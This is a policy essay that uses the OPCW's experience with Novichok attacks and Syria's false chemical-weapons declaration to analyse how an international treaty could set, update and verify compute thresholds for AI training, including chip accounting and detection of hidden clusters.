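On 4 March 2018, Sergei Skripal, a former Russian military intelligence officer convicted of treason in Russia, collapsed with his daughter Yulia in the centre of Salisbury. Someone had put a Novichok on his front door handle. Both survived, as did a police officer who went to the house. On 30 June, seven miles away in Amesbury, Charlie Rowley and his partner, Dawn Sturgess, opened what looked like a new bottle of perfume. Sturgess sprayed it on her wrists and died on 8 July.

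Rowley often searched bins for things to sell and could not reliably say where he had found the bottle. Hughes concluded that the attackers must have left it behind on 4 March, because they flew back to Moscow that day.

Within days of the first attack, Britain asked the OPCW for help. An OPCW team collected its own samples and sent them to approved laboratories in other countries, which confirmed Britain's identification of the agent. After Sturgess's death, a second team repeated the process and found the same agent. The contents of the bottle were 97 to 98 per cent pure, which would be very hard to achieve without the kind of facilities a state has. The OPCW's laboratories were working to a deadline and did not test whether the agent in both cases came from one batch. British scientists later found it highly likely that it did.

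The OPCW did not say who had made or used the agent. Kelle (2022), who worked at the OPCW until 2019, points out in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* that the OPCW's report on Salisbury did not even use the word Novichok.

The British prime minister, Theresa May, demanded an explanation by the end of the next day. Russia called the accusation "unfounded" and told Britain to use the Convention's clarification procedure, which would have given Russia ten days to answer. Britain never made a formal clarification request. According to Trapp, it treated the attack as a criminal case, used the OPCW to confirm its laboratory findings, and alluded to Russia's undeclared programme in official statements. But it never formally pursued the programme at the OPCW as a case of non-compliance.

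A formal case would probably have ended in another denial, but it would have separated two accusations that Britain had combined: that Russia was responsible for the Salisbury attack, and that its 1997 declaration was false. Russia could dispute the first, but the second did not depend on who carried out the attack. Nobody formally brought the second accusation, so the Executive Council never had to decide it.

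The inquiry reported in December 2025. The Irish Times' *Putin bears ‘moral responsibility’ for Novichok death of UK woman, inquiry finds* (2025) quotes the inquiry's conclusion that President Putin must have authorised the attempt on Skripal's life. L'Orient Today's *Putin authorised 2018 Novichok poisoning of ex-spy, UK inquiry says* reports that Hughes called the evidence of a Russian state attack "overwhelming". Russia has consistently denied involvement and calls the accusations propaganda.

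### What listing the agents could have changed

The general purpose criterion already made the attack a breach of the Convention, but routine inspectors had no reason to visit a laboratory that worked only on unlisted agents. They might also have missed the agents at a site they did visit. Instruments running in blinded mode would have shown no match, because the OPCW added Novichoks to its reference database only after the attack.

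An earlier listing would have removed those two obstacles, but it would probably not have prevented the attack. A state that hides a weapons programme will not declare the laboratory. Even an honest state does not have to declare a research, medical or pharmaceutical laboratory that makes less than 100 grams of Schedule 1 chemicals a year, and Hughes thought that a small quantity of the agent could kill many thousands of people. The drafters set the thresholds to reveal preparations for war, which require far more of an agent than an assassination does.

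### Two years to change a list

In April 2018 Guatemala asked whether the OPCW should amend the schedules. Later that month, Russia itself urged the Director-General to draft a change, but only a member state can propose one. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed a change on 16 October, according to OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019).

| Date | Step |
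|---|---|
| 16 October 2018 | The three Western states propose two families of Novichoks |
| 30 November 2018 | Russia proposes five groups of chemicals as a single package |
| 14 January 2019 | The Executive Council recommends the Western proposal; Russia distances itself but does not block it |
| 25 February 2019 | The Council votes down the Russian package |
| 9 April 2019 | Russia objects to the first result and Burundi to the second, so both proposals go to the Conference |
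| September 2019 | Russia drops one of its five groups |
| 27 November 2019 | The Conference adopts both proposals by consensus |
| 7 June 2020 | The changes take effect |

The Secretariat had found that one of Russia's five groups did not meet the treaty's criteria for Schedule 1. This finding gave other members a technical reason to reject the package and showed Russia what to remove. Russia also wanted to merge the two proposals, but the Western sponsors refused. OPCW (2019) records that the four states consulted each other, with the Secretariat taking part, before Russia submitted its revised version.

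Each side could then accept the other's list without giving up its own. Russia's list included compounds that the United States had studied as possible weapons during the Cold War, so the amendment did not single out Soviet work. The new entries also do not contain the word Novichok, which probably helped Russia accept them without admitting anything.

This was the Convention's fast procedure, reserved for technical changes. The Council has 90 days to make a recommendation, and members then have another 90 to object. An approved change takes effect 180 days after formal notice. Without an objection, the Western proposal could have become binding in October 2019, so Russia's objection delayed the change by about eight months.

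The Convention does not say what members must declare after a list changes, so the Secretariat had to work this out. OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020) gave states until 2 October 2020 to declare existing laboratories that intended to continue work with the new chemicals. States did not have to declare laboratories they had already dismantled. Costanzi and Koblentz note that in April 2018, a month after Britain's accusation, Russia had announced the demolition of its research centre at Shikhany. Former Soviet scientists say Novichoks were first developed there.

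### The agent used on Navalny

On 20 August 2020, 74 days after the amendment took effect, Alexei Navalny fell ill on a flight in Russia. Doctors treated him in Berlin, and Germany asked the OPCW for help. OPCW laboratories found a nerve agent that combined features of two of the new entries but matched neither.

Costanzi and Koblentz had warned of such a gap that April. Two of the new entries covered large families, but a third named a single compound, which left its close relatives off the list. They recommended adding the rest of that family and another family that Mirzayanov had described. Kelle concludes more broadly that no list will ever be complete. By one estimate he gives, the two new families covered at least 300 billion possible structures, but the next known attack still involved an agent outside them.

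Russia proposed an OPCW visit to look into the poisoning. The Director-General said several times that a team was ready, but it never went. Kelle wanted members to affirm at their 2023 review conference that the general purpose criterion applies to assassinations as well as wars, but the conference ended without an agreed final document. Such a statement would have removed one possible excuse, though inspectors would still have had no laboratory to visit.

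### How quickly a compute threshold goes out of date

A chemical list becomes outdated when someone makes a new agent, whereas a compute threshold becomes outdated continuously as training methods improve. Daley points out that a developer could comply with an outdated threshold and still produce the result it was meant to prevent.

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) measured this trend using more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023. It estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. The table applies these rates to a model at a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP today and shows how much compute the same performance would need after delays like those in the Novichok case.

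| Compute needed halves every | After 12 months (unopposed change) | After 20 months (proposal to effect) | After 27 months (Salisbury to effect) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 8 months | 3.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | 9.6 × 10²⁴ |
| 14 months | 5.5 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.6 × 10²⁵ |

At the middle rate, an AI treaty that reacted as slowly as the OPCW did would have a threshold ten times too high by the time the change took effect. The estimate is rough because it measures how well models predict text, not their ability to help with a weapon. It also stops in 2023, so it may understate the current pace.

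Whether the threshold should fall depends on its purpose. If it is meant to warn rivals about the largest runs, it could stay where it is or rise, since the compute used for frontier training has grown about sixteenfold every two years. If it is meant to catch a particular dangerous ability, it would have to fall eightfold in the same period at the middle rate. A treaty that pursued both goals would need two thresholds, which would move 128-fold apart in two years if the first rose with frontier compute.

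### Gains from runs too small to declare

Developers can also improve a finished model with very little additional training. In *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining*, Davidson and colleagues (2023) surveyed techniques such as fine-tuning and teaching a model to use software tools. Most improved test results as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some as much as a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 per cent of the original training.

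Distillation, in which one model learns from another's answers, can take even less computing power. In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that it had trained smaller models on about 800,000 examples prepared with its R1 model. One with 32 billion weights solved 73 per cent of the problems in an American mathematics contest. A model of the same size, which DeepSeek had trained by large-scale practice without R1's answers, solved 47 per cent.

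Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, or fragment of a word. If each example had 5,000 tokens and the model went through the set twice, the distillation would have taken about 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP. That is about one 65,000th of the 10²⁶ threshold, and sixteen H100-class chips could do it in three days.

Other gains require no training. In September 2024, OpenAI's o1 model solved 74 per cent of the problems in the same contest with one attempt at each. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised the score to 83 per cent, and using a scoring program to choose among 1,000 answers raised it to 93 per cent. The contest is easy for current models, but the results show how much an operator can gain by using more computing to run a model.

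These methods weaken a compute threshold less than the perfume bottle weakened the schedules. A few grams of nerve agent are equally deadly whether they come from a small batch or a large stockpile. A distilled model depends on a stronger model already trained, and usually remains weaker than it. Distillation therefore helps followers catch up more than it helps a state take a secret lead. A treaty meant to give warning of such a lead could allow much of it, but a treaty meant to keep weapons expertise from spreading could not.

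California's SB 53 adds the compute used in later training to the parent model's total. That approach would work for a developer that fine-tunes its own model, but it would work badly for one that trains a model on answers collected from a rival's public service, because that developer would not know how much compute the rival had used.

### What a published list gives away

Publishing a compute threshold is much safer than publishing a nerve agent's structure, since the number 10²⁶ does not help anyone train a model, but publishing the reason for changing the threshold might. If a treaty body suddenly cut the threshold to a quarter of its value, developers would infer that someone had found a far more efficient training method, and they would learn where to look from a published explanation. The body could reveal less by making small changes on fixed dates and showing the technical evidence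 only to experts whom the member states had cleared.

Secrecy about Novichoks may have slowed their spread, but it also left the OPCW without reference data, and in 2018 its scientific advisers had little information to work with. An AI inspectorate that kept efficient training methods secret from its own staff would have the same problem. Its inspectors might see a cluster perform 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and not realise how capable a model that much computation could now produce.

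### From a substance to a culprit

The OPCW identified the Salisbury agent within weeks. Detectives had to work out who had used it from camera footage, phone records and the suspects' travel, and the public inquiry reported more than seven years after the attack. Chemical analysis contributed to the case, since the agent's purity suggested that a state was involved and the probable batch match linked the two towns, but it could not show who had been at Skripal's door.

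An inspectorate that found a powerful, undeclared model would be in a similar position. The model's abilities might suggest that someone had carried out a large training run, but would not show where or on whose orders. A company might have trained it on rented chips in another country, distilled it from a rival's model, or stolen it. Comparing weights could sometimes establish a link, as the batch match did, because a fine-tuned model's weights usually remain close to its parent's. Naming a culprit would require rental contracts, payment records and witnesses.

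The reference rule makes it easier to assign responsibility than it was in the Salisbury case, if inspectors find the cluster as well as the model. The state where the cluster is located must declare large runs there, so the inspectorate could hold it responsible without proving who gave the order. If inspectors had only a copy of the model, they could not tell which state had broken the rule.

### Who should be able to change the threshold

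Each way of updating a threshold gives a different party the chance to abuse it.

| Method | Likely time | Who could abuse it | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full treaty amendment | Years | The state with the most efficient training methods | Refuses a cut that would expose its own runs |
| Technical committee | Weeks or months | Leading companies, or governments that supply the experts | Favours a number that burdens competitors |
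| Expiry date | Fixed in advance | Whichever side prefers what happens on expiry | Refuses to renew |

A full amendment is also weak because the state with the best methods may be the only one that knows the threshold is too high, just as Russia knew best what the schedules lacked. The Convention's fast procedure makes obstruction harder, because an objection only sends the matter to the Conference, which can settle it by a two-thirds vote if consensus fails. A treaty between the United States and China alone would have no such majority, so either country could block any change.

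A technical committee could act much faster. The Novichok case is somewhat encouraging because Russia withdrew its disputed group of chemicals after technical staff had judged it against written criteria. An AI treaty could set a similar test, such as the least compute any known method needs to reach an agreed score. But companies keep their best methods secret, so the committee would have to rely on information from the companies it was regulating. A large developer might argue for a low threshold because it would burden smaller competitors with paperwork. A government might want one because it would let inspectors into more of a rival's data centres.

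Limits on the committee's power would reduce these risks. For instance, the treaty could cap changes to the threshold at a factor of four a year and let member states overturn any change by vote. That cap would keep up with the middle estimate of progress, which implies a factor of 2.8 a year, but not with the fastest, which implies 5.3.

The effect of an expiry date depends on what happens if the parties fail to agree. If the rule lapses, any state that dislikes it can end it by refusing to renew. The treaty could instead cut the threshold automatically, for example by half every eight months. Waiting would then give a state more access to its rival's sites, so a state that wanted looser rules would have to negotiate.

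An automatic cut would also need a floor. Starting from 10²⁶ FLOP, it would lower the threshold to about 1.3 × 10²⁵ after two years and 1.6 × 10²⁴ after four. At the faster rate used earlier, 100 B200 chips could reach the lower figure in 80 days, and no inspectorate could watch every cluster of that size. Below some point, the parties would have to ask only for a simple declaration and reserve continuous monitoring for the largest sites.

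Opponents could use any of these procedures to wreck the treaty, for instance by demanding a threshold too low to enforce. Daley wants any technical work on AI verification to proceed in short cycles that allow revision. An automatic cut with a floor, which a committee could adjust within fixed limits, would suit that approach and give opponents the fewest chances to obstruct.

The treaty should also state what happens to training runs already in progress when the threshold changes. The OPCW's guidance gave existing laboratories 117 days to declare themselves after the new lists took effect. With the same grace period, a developer could start a 90-day run on the day a lower threshold took effect and finish it almost four weeks before the declaration was due.

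## Syria: a false declaration and inspectors who needed consent

Russia left the Novichoks out of its declaration, and no member ever raised the omission with the Executive Council. Syria's declaration was also false, but the OPCW's staff reported its gaps to the Council for more than ten years. A Security Council resolution backed them, and they had wider powers than inspectors had held in any other member state. They still needed visas and protection from the Syrian government to go anywhere, and the government kept part of its arsenal hidden until rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024.

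### Most of the arsenal gone within a year

On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying sarin struck Ghouta, a group of opposition-held suburbs of Damascus. Flatoff (2026) puts the dead at about 1,400 in *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*. The United States prepared to bomb Syria, and Russia, Syria's ally, proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons instead. Under pressure from both countries, Syria joined the Convention on 14 September to avoid the airstrikes (Arab News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026)). Two weeks later, the Executive Council ordered Syria to eliminate its programme by mid-2014, and the Security Council made the order legally binding the same day.

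Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, mostly ingredients for nerve agents, along with some 1,230 empty munitions and 41 facilities at 23 sites. Inspectors reached 21 of the sites within a month, during a civil war. Ships took the most dangerous chemicals out of the port of Latakia, the last of them in June 2014. An American ship neutralised about 600 tonnes at sea, and plants in Europe and the United States had dealt with the rest by January 2016. The Secretariat has verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities that Syria declared, according to OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026).

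### The power that no member used

The Council's order also let any member state name a site as part of the Syrian programme. The Secretariat then had to inspect it as soon as possible, unless the Director-General found the request unwarranted or the parties settled it by consultation. Unlike with a challenge inspection, the Council could not vote to stop the visit.

No member ever named a site in Syria for a challenge inspection, which counts against the view that the voting rules explain why such inspections go unused. The diplomatic risk was also small, since Syria had just admitted to having chemical weapons and few governments would have called a request abusive. Members did have practical reasons to hold back, since the Syrian army could have emptied a building before inspectors got through the front lines, and an empty building would have helped Assad. But they also made no request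 after 2018, when the fighting around Damascus had largely ended.

An AI treaty that only made accusations easier could have the same result, which is another reason to prefer a yearly quota of visits.

### Twenty-six questions about a declaration

In 2014 the Secretariat set up a group of experts, the Declaration Assessment Team, to review Syria's declaration. They interviewed Syrian scientists and officers, took samples, and checked whether the raw materials Syria had acquired matched the weapons it said it had made. Over the years they raised 26 issues and closed seven. One of the larger issues was that Syria said it had converted about 2,000 chemical bombs to carry ordinary explosives but could not document this. At a military research centre, the team's samples contained traces of nerve agents that Syria had not declared there.

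Syria repeatedly amended its declaration when the team confronted it with evidence. Each amendment showed that the original was incomplete, but the team could not tell how much was still missing because it had no independent record of what Syria had produced.

The team also depended on the government it was investigating. In 2021 Syria refused a visa to the team's lead expert, and formal consultations stalled. That summer Syria told the Secretariat that an airstrike had destroyed two chlorine cylinders, evidence from an attack on the town of Douma. Inspectors had last seen the cylinders about 60 kilometres from the reported strike site, and the Secretariat had told Syria not to move them. In the OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General Under Agenda Item 6(C)* (2025), Fernando Arias, then head of the organisation, described the whole period as "11 years of obstruction by the former regime".

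### Four bodies and one veto

Chemical attacks resumed in 2014, many of them with chlorine that helicopters dropped in barrels or gas cylinders. The Secretariat created a Fact-Finding Mission, which could establish whether someone had used a toxic chemical but had no mandate to name the culprit. Governments set up two more bodies to identify who was responsible.

| Body | Question | Created by | What happened to it |
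|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration Assessment Team, 2014 | Is Syria's declaration complete? | OPCW Secretariat | Its work passed to the OPCW's Office of Special Missions in 2025 |
| Fact-Finding Mission, 2014 | Did someone use a toxic chemical? | OPCW Secretariat | Its work continues in the same office |
| UN-OPCW Joint Investigative Mechanism, 2015 | Who used it? | UN Security Council | Ended in November 2017 after Russian vetoes |
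| Investigation and Identification Team, 2018 | Who used it? | OPCW Conference | Its work continues in the same office |

Russia voted for the joint mechanism in 2015. The mechanism's investigators later blamed the Syrian government for three chlorine attacks and for the sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, and the Islamic State for two mustard gas attacks. The finding on Khan Shaykhun relied partly on Syria's own stockpile. OPCW laboratories had analysed the nerve-agent ingredients that Syria surrendered in 2014, and they found the same chemical markers in samples from the attack. Syria's declaration was incomplete, but it had still given investigators something to compare new evidence with.

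Russia vetoed an extension of the mechanism on 24 October 2017, two days before the investigators delivered that finding, and vetoed two more attempts in November. The mandate then ran out. The mechanism could continue only if the Security Council voted to renew it, so Russia could end it without winning an argument about the evidence.

No state has a veto in the OPCW's Conference. In June 2018 Britain and its allies called a special session and proposed that the OPCW itself identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. The Conference agreed by 82 votes to 24, more than the two-thirds majority it needed. In 2019 Arias told members that Syria would not issue visas to the new team of investigators or let them see confidential information about its programme (Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW*). The team worked from outside the country, using samples, munition fragments, flight data and witnesses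 who had left.

Their first report came out in April 2020. Abdulghany's *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights* recounts that they found reasonable grounds to believe the Syrian air force had used sarin twice and chlorine once in Ltamenah in March 2017. That July, the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the facilities behind those attacks, declare its remaining weapons and resolve the open issues. The decision passed with 29 votes, one more than it needed, but Syria met none of the three requirements.

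In April 2021 the Conference suspended some of Syria's rights by 87 votes to 15, with 34 abstentions, according to the Oman Observer. The OPCW had never imposed such a penalty on a member (Newsday). Syria could no longer vote, stand for the Executive Council or hold office, but it could still attend meetings and circulate documents. The penalty came four years after the attacks in Ltamenah, and it is hard to see why it would have troubled a government fighting for survival.

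### The dispute over the Douma report

On 7 April 2018, an attack on Douma, near Damascus, killed 43 people. In March 2019, the Fact-Finding Mission reported reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine. One yellow gas cylinder lay on a roof and another on a bed.

In May 2019 someone leaked a paper by Ian Henderson, an OPCW inspector. Henderson thought people had more likely placed the cylinders by hand than dropped them from an aircraft. If so, the opposition, which held the town, could have staged the attack. Further leaks showed that a second inspector had accused managers of overstating the evidence in a draft report. Russia and Syria cited both men as proof that the OPCW had given in to Western pressure.

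The Secretariat commissioned an inquiry into the leaks, and Arias published its results in February 2020. He said Henderson had played only a minor supporting role and had never belonged to the mission, which Henderson disputed. The other inspector had left in August 2018, before most of the analysis. Arias concluded that the two could not accept that the evidence did not support their views. He also noted that the mission had obtained its own studies of the cylinders from independent experts.

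This reply addressed what the inspectors had been able to know, but it did little to satisfy people who wanted an answer to Henderson's engineering argument. The Investigation and Identification Team gave a better answer in January 2023, when it published a second examination. The team tested and rejected the staging theory, and found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped both cylinders. By then the accusation of a cover-up had circulated for more than three years.

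An AI inspectorate should expect more disputes like this, because its evidence would be mostly estimates. It could publish dissenting technical opinions next to its main finding, with a response to each. Opponents would quote the published dissents, but less effectively than they quote leaked ones.

### What turned up after Assad fell

Syria's new government, under Ahmed al-Sharaa, accepted all the OPCW's mandates in February 2025, and teams began visiting sites in March. By January 2026 they had visited 19 locations, only four of which the old government had declared (Global Issues' *Syria signals renewed cooperation on chemical weapons destruction* (2026)). The OPCW lists 26 declared locations and says that over 100 others may have been involved in the programme.

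Early on, inspectors found a chemical warfare agent in decaying, buried barrels, and further samples contained a second agent. Near Aleppo, 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared after Syria reported them to the Secretariat, and the army opened an investigation. In March 2026 the war between Iran and the US and Israel forced the OPCW's staff to leave Syria for several weeks. Flatoff reports that Israel had already bombed known chemical weapons sites after Assad's fall, to keep the contents from extremists. Those strikes may also have destroyed evidence.

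The main discovery came in May, when a team visiting high-priority undeclared sites found dozens of bombs and rockets, along with chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents. Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, Mohamad Katoub, said there were more than 70 munitions. The National's *Syria finds remnants of Assad's chemical weapons* (2026) reports that searchers also recovered ingredients for sarin, mixing equipment and hexamine, an additive Assad's forces used to make sarin. The bombs were of the type used in Ltamenah and Khan Shaykhun, and the rockets were of the type fired at Ghouta (Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria* (2026)).

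In June Syria amended its declaration to add another production facility, a chemical used in making nerve agents, empty munitions and two storage sites. In August inspectors watched workers destroy 42 aerial bombs. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, told the Security Council that this was the first verified destruction of Syrian chemical munitions since 2014 (United Nations' *The situation in the Middle East* (2026)). ThePrint explains that the bombs were unfilled, so the operation did not destroy any chemical agent.

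The Executive Council restored Syria's rights by consensus on 9 July 2026, when 19 of the 26 issues were still open. The 2021 decision had allowed only the Conference to do this, and only after the Director-General confirmed that Syria had completed all the measures. But in November 2025 the Conference authorized the Council to act on "any progress made", adding that its decision set no precedent (OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025)).

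At the next Conference, from 23 to 27 November 2026, a Syrian minister recalled that the matter had been close to deadlock two years earlier (Shatta, 2026, *La Syrie démantèle l'héritage des armes chimiques*). Sabrina Dallafior, who had succeeded Arias, reported that a team had identified more suspected equipment earlier that month. She had also agreed with Syrian ministers to speed up the work, according to a report by Syria's state news agency (Ibrahim, 2026, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*).

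Inspectors visited a little over 20 locations in their first 14 months. At that rate, the remaining locations would take about six years. Abdulghany, who follows the issue at a Syrian human rights organisation, cites an OPCW estimate that the work will need another €12.3 million in 2027.

### What the inspectors had got right

The Secretariat had correctly said since 2014 that Syria's declaration was incomplete. Its investigators had also attributed the attacks to weapons that the government claimed it no longer had. Finding munitions of the same types in former government stores supports those conclusions but cannot show who fired a particular rocket.

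A British diplomat went further and told the Security Council that the find disproved Assad's claim to have had no active programme after 2014 (Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Analyzing 34 Sealed Boxes of Documents Handed Over from Syria*). The munitions alone do not quite prove that, because empty bombs could have been in storage since before 2013. The question may be settled by documents, of which the new government had handed over more than 60,000 pages by June 2026 (Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026)). The old government had largely kept such evidence from the inspectors.

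The Secretariat kept asking about undeclared munitions, and the finds show that Syria had some. This does not fit Russia's explanation for the long delay. Russia's delegate told the Security Council in September that the matter could have ended much earlier if the Secretariat had acted in good faith instead of prolonging it to put pressure on Syria.

The inspectors lacked a list of the places to inspect. Before the May discovery, they had concluded that Syria should probably have declared at least four of the locations they had visited. That is about one in five, which would suggest another 20 among the hundred or so suspected sites, or fewer if the teams visited the most promising ones first. Either the Secretariat or its members knew of these places before 2024 and failed to use the 2013 power to inspect them, or they didn't know and their intelligence was also poor.

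### How much the effort achieved

The first point in the OPCW's favour is that Syria surrendered 1,300 tonnes of its chemical stock, so the Islamic State could not capture it when it was overrunning eastern Syria in the summer of 2014. The group later used mustard gas. No later attack killed nearly as many people as the one on Ghouta, probably in part because the government had lost most of its sarin programme. Russian air support from 2015 and American threats may also be reasons.

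The Syrian government kept using chemical weapons for years while inspectors questioned it about them. American airstrikes in 2017 and 2018 did not produce an honest declaration either. Nanar Hawach of the International Crisis Group, which studies conflicts, told Arab News that a change of government had exposed the weapons after a decade of threats, sanctions and strikes had failed to do so. He thinks the new leaders are cooperating because they want sanctions relief and acceptance abroad.

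That is probably right about the cause, but the preparation mattered more than it implies. Syria's obligations remained in force after Assad's fall, and the new government inherited a list of 26 specific questions from people who had studied the programme for a decade. Syria has arrested 18 suspects and is preparing its first trial for the use of chemical weapons. Prosecutors will have samples and interviews that investigators collected at the time.

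Waiting this long for access would be much less useful in AI. A bomb from 2013 was still dangerous in 2026, and inspectors could still find and destroy it. A model from a hidden training run would be obsolete in a few years, so the old government would already have had all the advantage the model could give by the time a new one opened the archives.

### What improvised missions cost

In Syria, governments and the Secretariat worked mostly through special bodies they had created for the purpose, outside the Convention's own procedures. Trapp wrote in 2019 that the OPCW had yet to face the full institutional, reputational, legal and political consequences of the controversy over whether investigations to name culprits were wise, or even legal.

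In November 2025, several delegations were still raising the OPCW's role in naming culprits, and Director-General Arias went back over the background to the 2018 vote that created that role (OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General to the Conference of the States Parties* (2025)). When a mandate is written during a crisis, the accused state can dispute the mandate as well as the accusation. Syria could refuse to deal with the Investigation and Identification Team on the ground that the Convention had never mentioned one, without having to discuss the sarin.

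Special missions also tend to need separate funding. Donors support the Syrian work through a trust fund, and they are often the accusers. An AI treaty should therefore settle who may investigate a doubtful declaration, who may say which state was responsible, and which budget pays for the work before anyone is accused. Governments agree to such powers more easily when they don't know which of them will be investigated first.

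### Counting chips from the factory

The Declaration Assessment Team started from Syria's own account and looked for holes in it. Inspectors looking for undeclared AI chips could start from the suppliers' accounts, because a few companies make nearly all the advanced chips and give each one a serial number. For each state, they would keep a running total:

unexplained chips = chips made or imported − chips exported − chips at declared sites − chips destroyed in front of inspectors

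The total has to be very accurate to be useful. Suppose a state has acquired 2 million H100-class chips. About 7,900 of them could complete a training run at the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold within a year, so inspectors would have to account for 99.6 per cent of the chips to rule out such a run. If they accounted for 99 per cent, the missing 20,000 chips could finish a run in under five months. Judging by the discrepancies in the OPCW's trade figures, this accuracy would be hard to achieve.

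Syria's 2,000 converted bombs suggest the most obvious way to cheat, which is to report chips as scrapped and keep them. Chips fail, and companies replace old ones, so some losses are expected. If inspectors accepted such reports without checking, a state with 2 million chips could hide 100,000 in a year by claiming to have scrapped 5 per cent. Inspectors should therefore subtract from a state's total only chips whose destruction they have witnessed or whose remains they have matched with a serial number.

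Chips made before the treaty would be harder to account for, because millions are already in use and many have changed hands. Each state would have to make an initial declaration, as Syria did, and inspectors would have to check it against old sales records. Governments could make this check easier by requiring chipmakers and dealers to keep those records now.

A state that makes its own chips could also understate its output. About 60 chips of the H100's size fit on a silicon wafer, and a factory discards many of them as faulty. Suppose a factory processes 1,000 wafers a month, and the state declares that 30 per cent of the chips work when 50 per cent do. It would report 18,000 working chips when it had 30,000, leaving 12,000 a month for a secret cluster. Inspectors could check wafer deliveries from outside, but they would need to be in the factory to check the failure rate. This matters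 most for China, which is building up its own chip production.

### Looking for the power and the building

Where the chip count is incomplete, inspectors would have to look for the cluster itself. Its size depends on how quickly the state wants to train its model. The table assumes that each H100-class chip needs 1.4 kilowatts and each B200 needs 2 kilowatts, including a share of the networking and cooling.

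| Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP | H100-class chips | Power | B200s with 8-bit numbers | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 96,000 | 135 MW | 17,000 | 34 MW |
| 90 days | 32,000 | 45 MW | 5,700 | 11 MW |
| One year | 7,900 | 11 MW | 1,400 | 3 MW |

A site that draws 135 megawatts needs its own substation, rows of cooling units and probably large backup generators. Satellites can photograph all of these during construction, often a year or more before the chips arrive. Chemical inspectors rarely had such early warning, because a small nerve-agent laboratory looks like any other laboratory.

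A site that draws 3 megawatts uses about as much electricity as a large hospital and could fit in an ordinary warehouse. A state could also put a medium-sized cluster beside a heavy user of electricity. A cluster drawing 11 megawatts would add only about 2 per cent to the demand of a 500-megawatt aluminium smelter, which changes in production might explain. Satellites and power data are therefore much better at exposing a state in a hurry than a patient one. Against a patient state, inspectors would depend more on the chip count and on informants.

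### Using intelligence from governments

National intelligence services will usually know more than an inspectorate, and they share it when it suits them. In September 2007 Israel bombed a building at al-Kibar in eastern Syria. The United States had pictures from inside showing a nearly finished nuclear reactor, but did not brief the International Atomic Energy Agency until April 2008. Syria allowed the agency's inspectors one visit that June, after it had cleared the ruins and put up a new building. The inspectors found particles of processed uranium, and Syria refused them further access. In 2011 the agency concluded that the building had very likely been a reactor and reported Syria to the Security Council, which took no action.

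Closer cooperation has its own dangers. The UN commission that disarmed Iraq in the 1990s relied on American spy planes and intelligence. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the commission's work to listen in on Iraqi communications. Iraq had long accused the inspectors of spying, and the reports gave it evidence. The Security Council replaced the commission within a year.

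An AI inspectorate could accept tips from any member but act on a tip only if its own data supported it, for example by showing a gap in the chip count or an unexplained power connection. It would then have evidence to show the council without revealing the source of the tip. Inspectors could tell a government whether its tip had been useful, but should otherwise give it only the information they give every member.

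### When governments block a finding

The joint investigation ended because the Security Council had to vote to renew its mandate, and Russia vetoed the renewal. Drafters can instead write a mandate that continues until the Council votes to end it. Under that rule, Russia could not have used its veto to end the investigation, and any other permanent member could have vetoed a resolution to end it.

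The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran applied this idea to penalties. Any of the main parties could report a serious breach, and UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in September. Russia and China could not veto the sanctions' return, but they declared it void, and the procedure could not make them enforce the sanctions.

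Under an AI treaty, the states that supply chips and chipmaking equipment could impose the strongest penalty. They could agree in advance to suspend deliveries 30 days after the inspectorate found an undeclared training run, unless two thirds of the members voted against the suspension. Chips already in the country would keep working, but if frontier training compute kept growing at its recent pace, a state with no new chips would quickly fall behind. This is a much heavier penalty than losing voting rights in The Hague. It would be weak against the United States, whose companies design most of the chips, and would become weaker against China as Chinese factories improved.

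The inspectorate should also publish its technical findings automatically, along with any evidence that members can safely see. In Syria, published reports gave 87 governments a basis for acting when the Security Council could not. Individual governments and courts could also use the reports without waiting for a collective decision.

The conditions for lifting a penalty need as much care. The Conference required Syria to resolve every issue with its declaration, but Katoub doubts that anyone can now produce a completely accurate one, according to Flatoff. Members had to write an exception to reward a government that was opening its sites. An AI treaty could lift penalties in return for acts that inspectors can confirm, such as handing over purchase records, admitting resident inspectors and surrendering undeclared chips.

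None of these voting rules would help in a treaty between the United States and China alone, because no majority could outvote the accused. A finding of a violation could only permit the other side to respond. The treaty could specify the response, for example by letting the injured state conduct one undeclared training run of the same size, or withhold its own declarations until inspectors had access to the site. Each government would then know roughly the consequences of cheating, and a single violation would be less likely to end the agreement.
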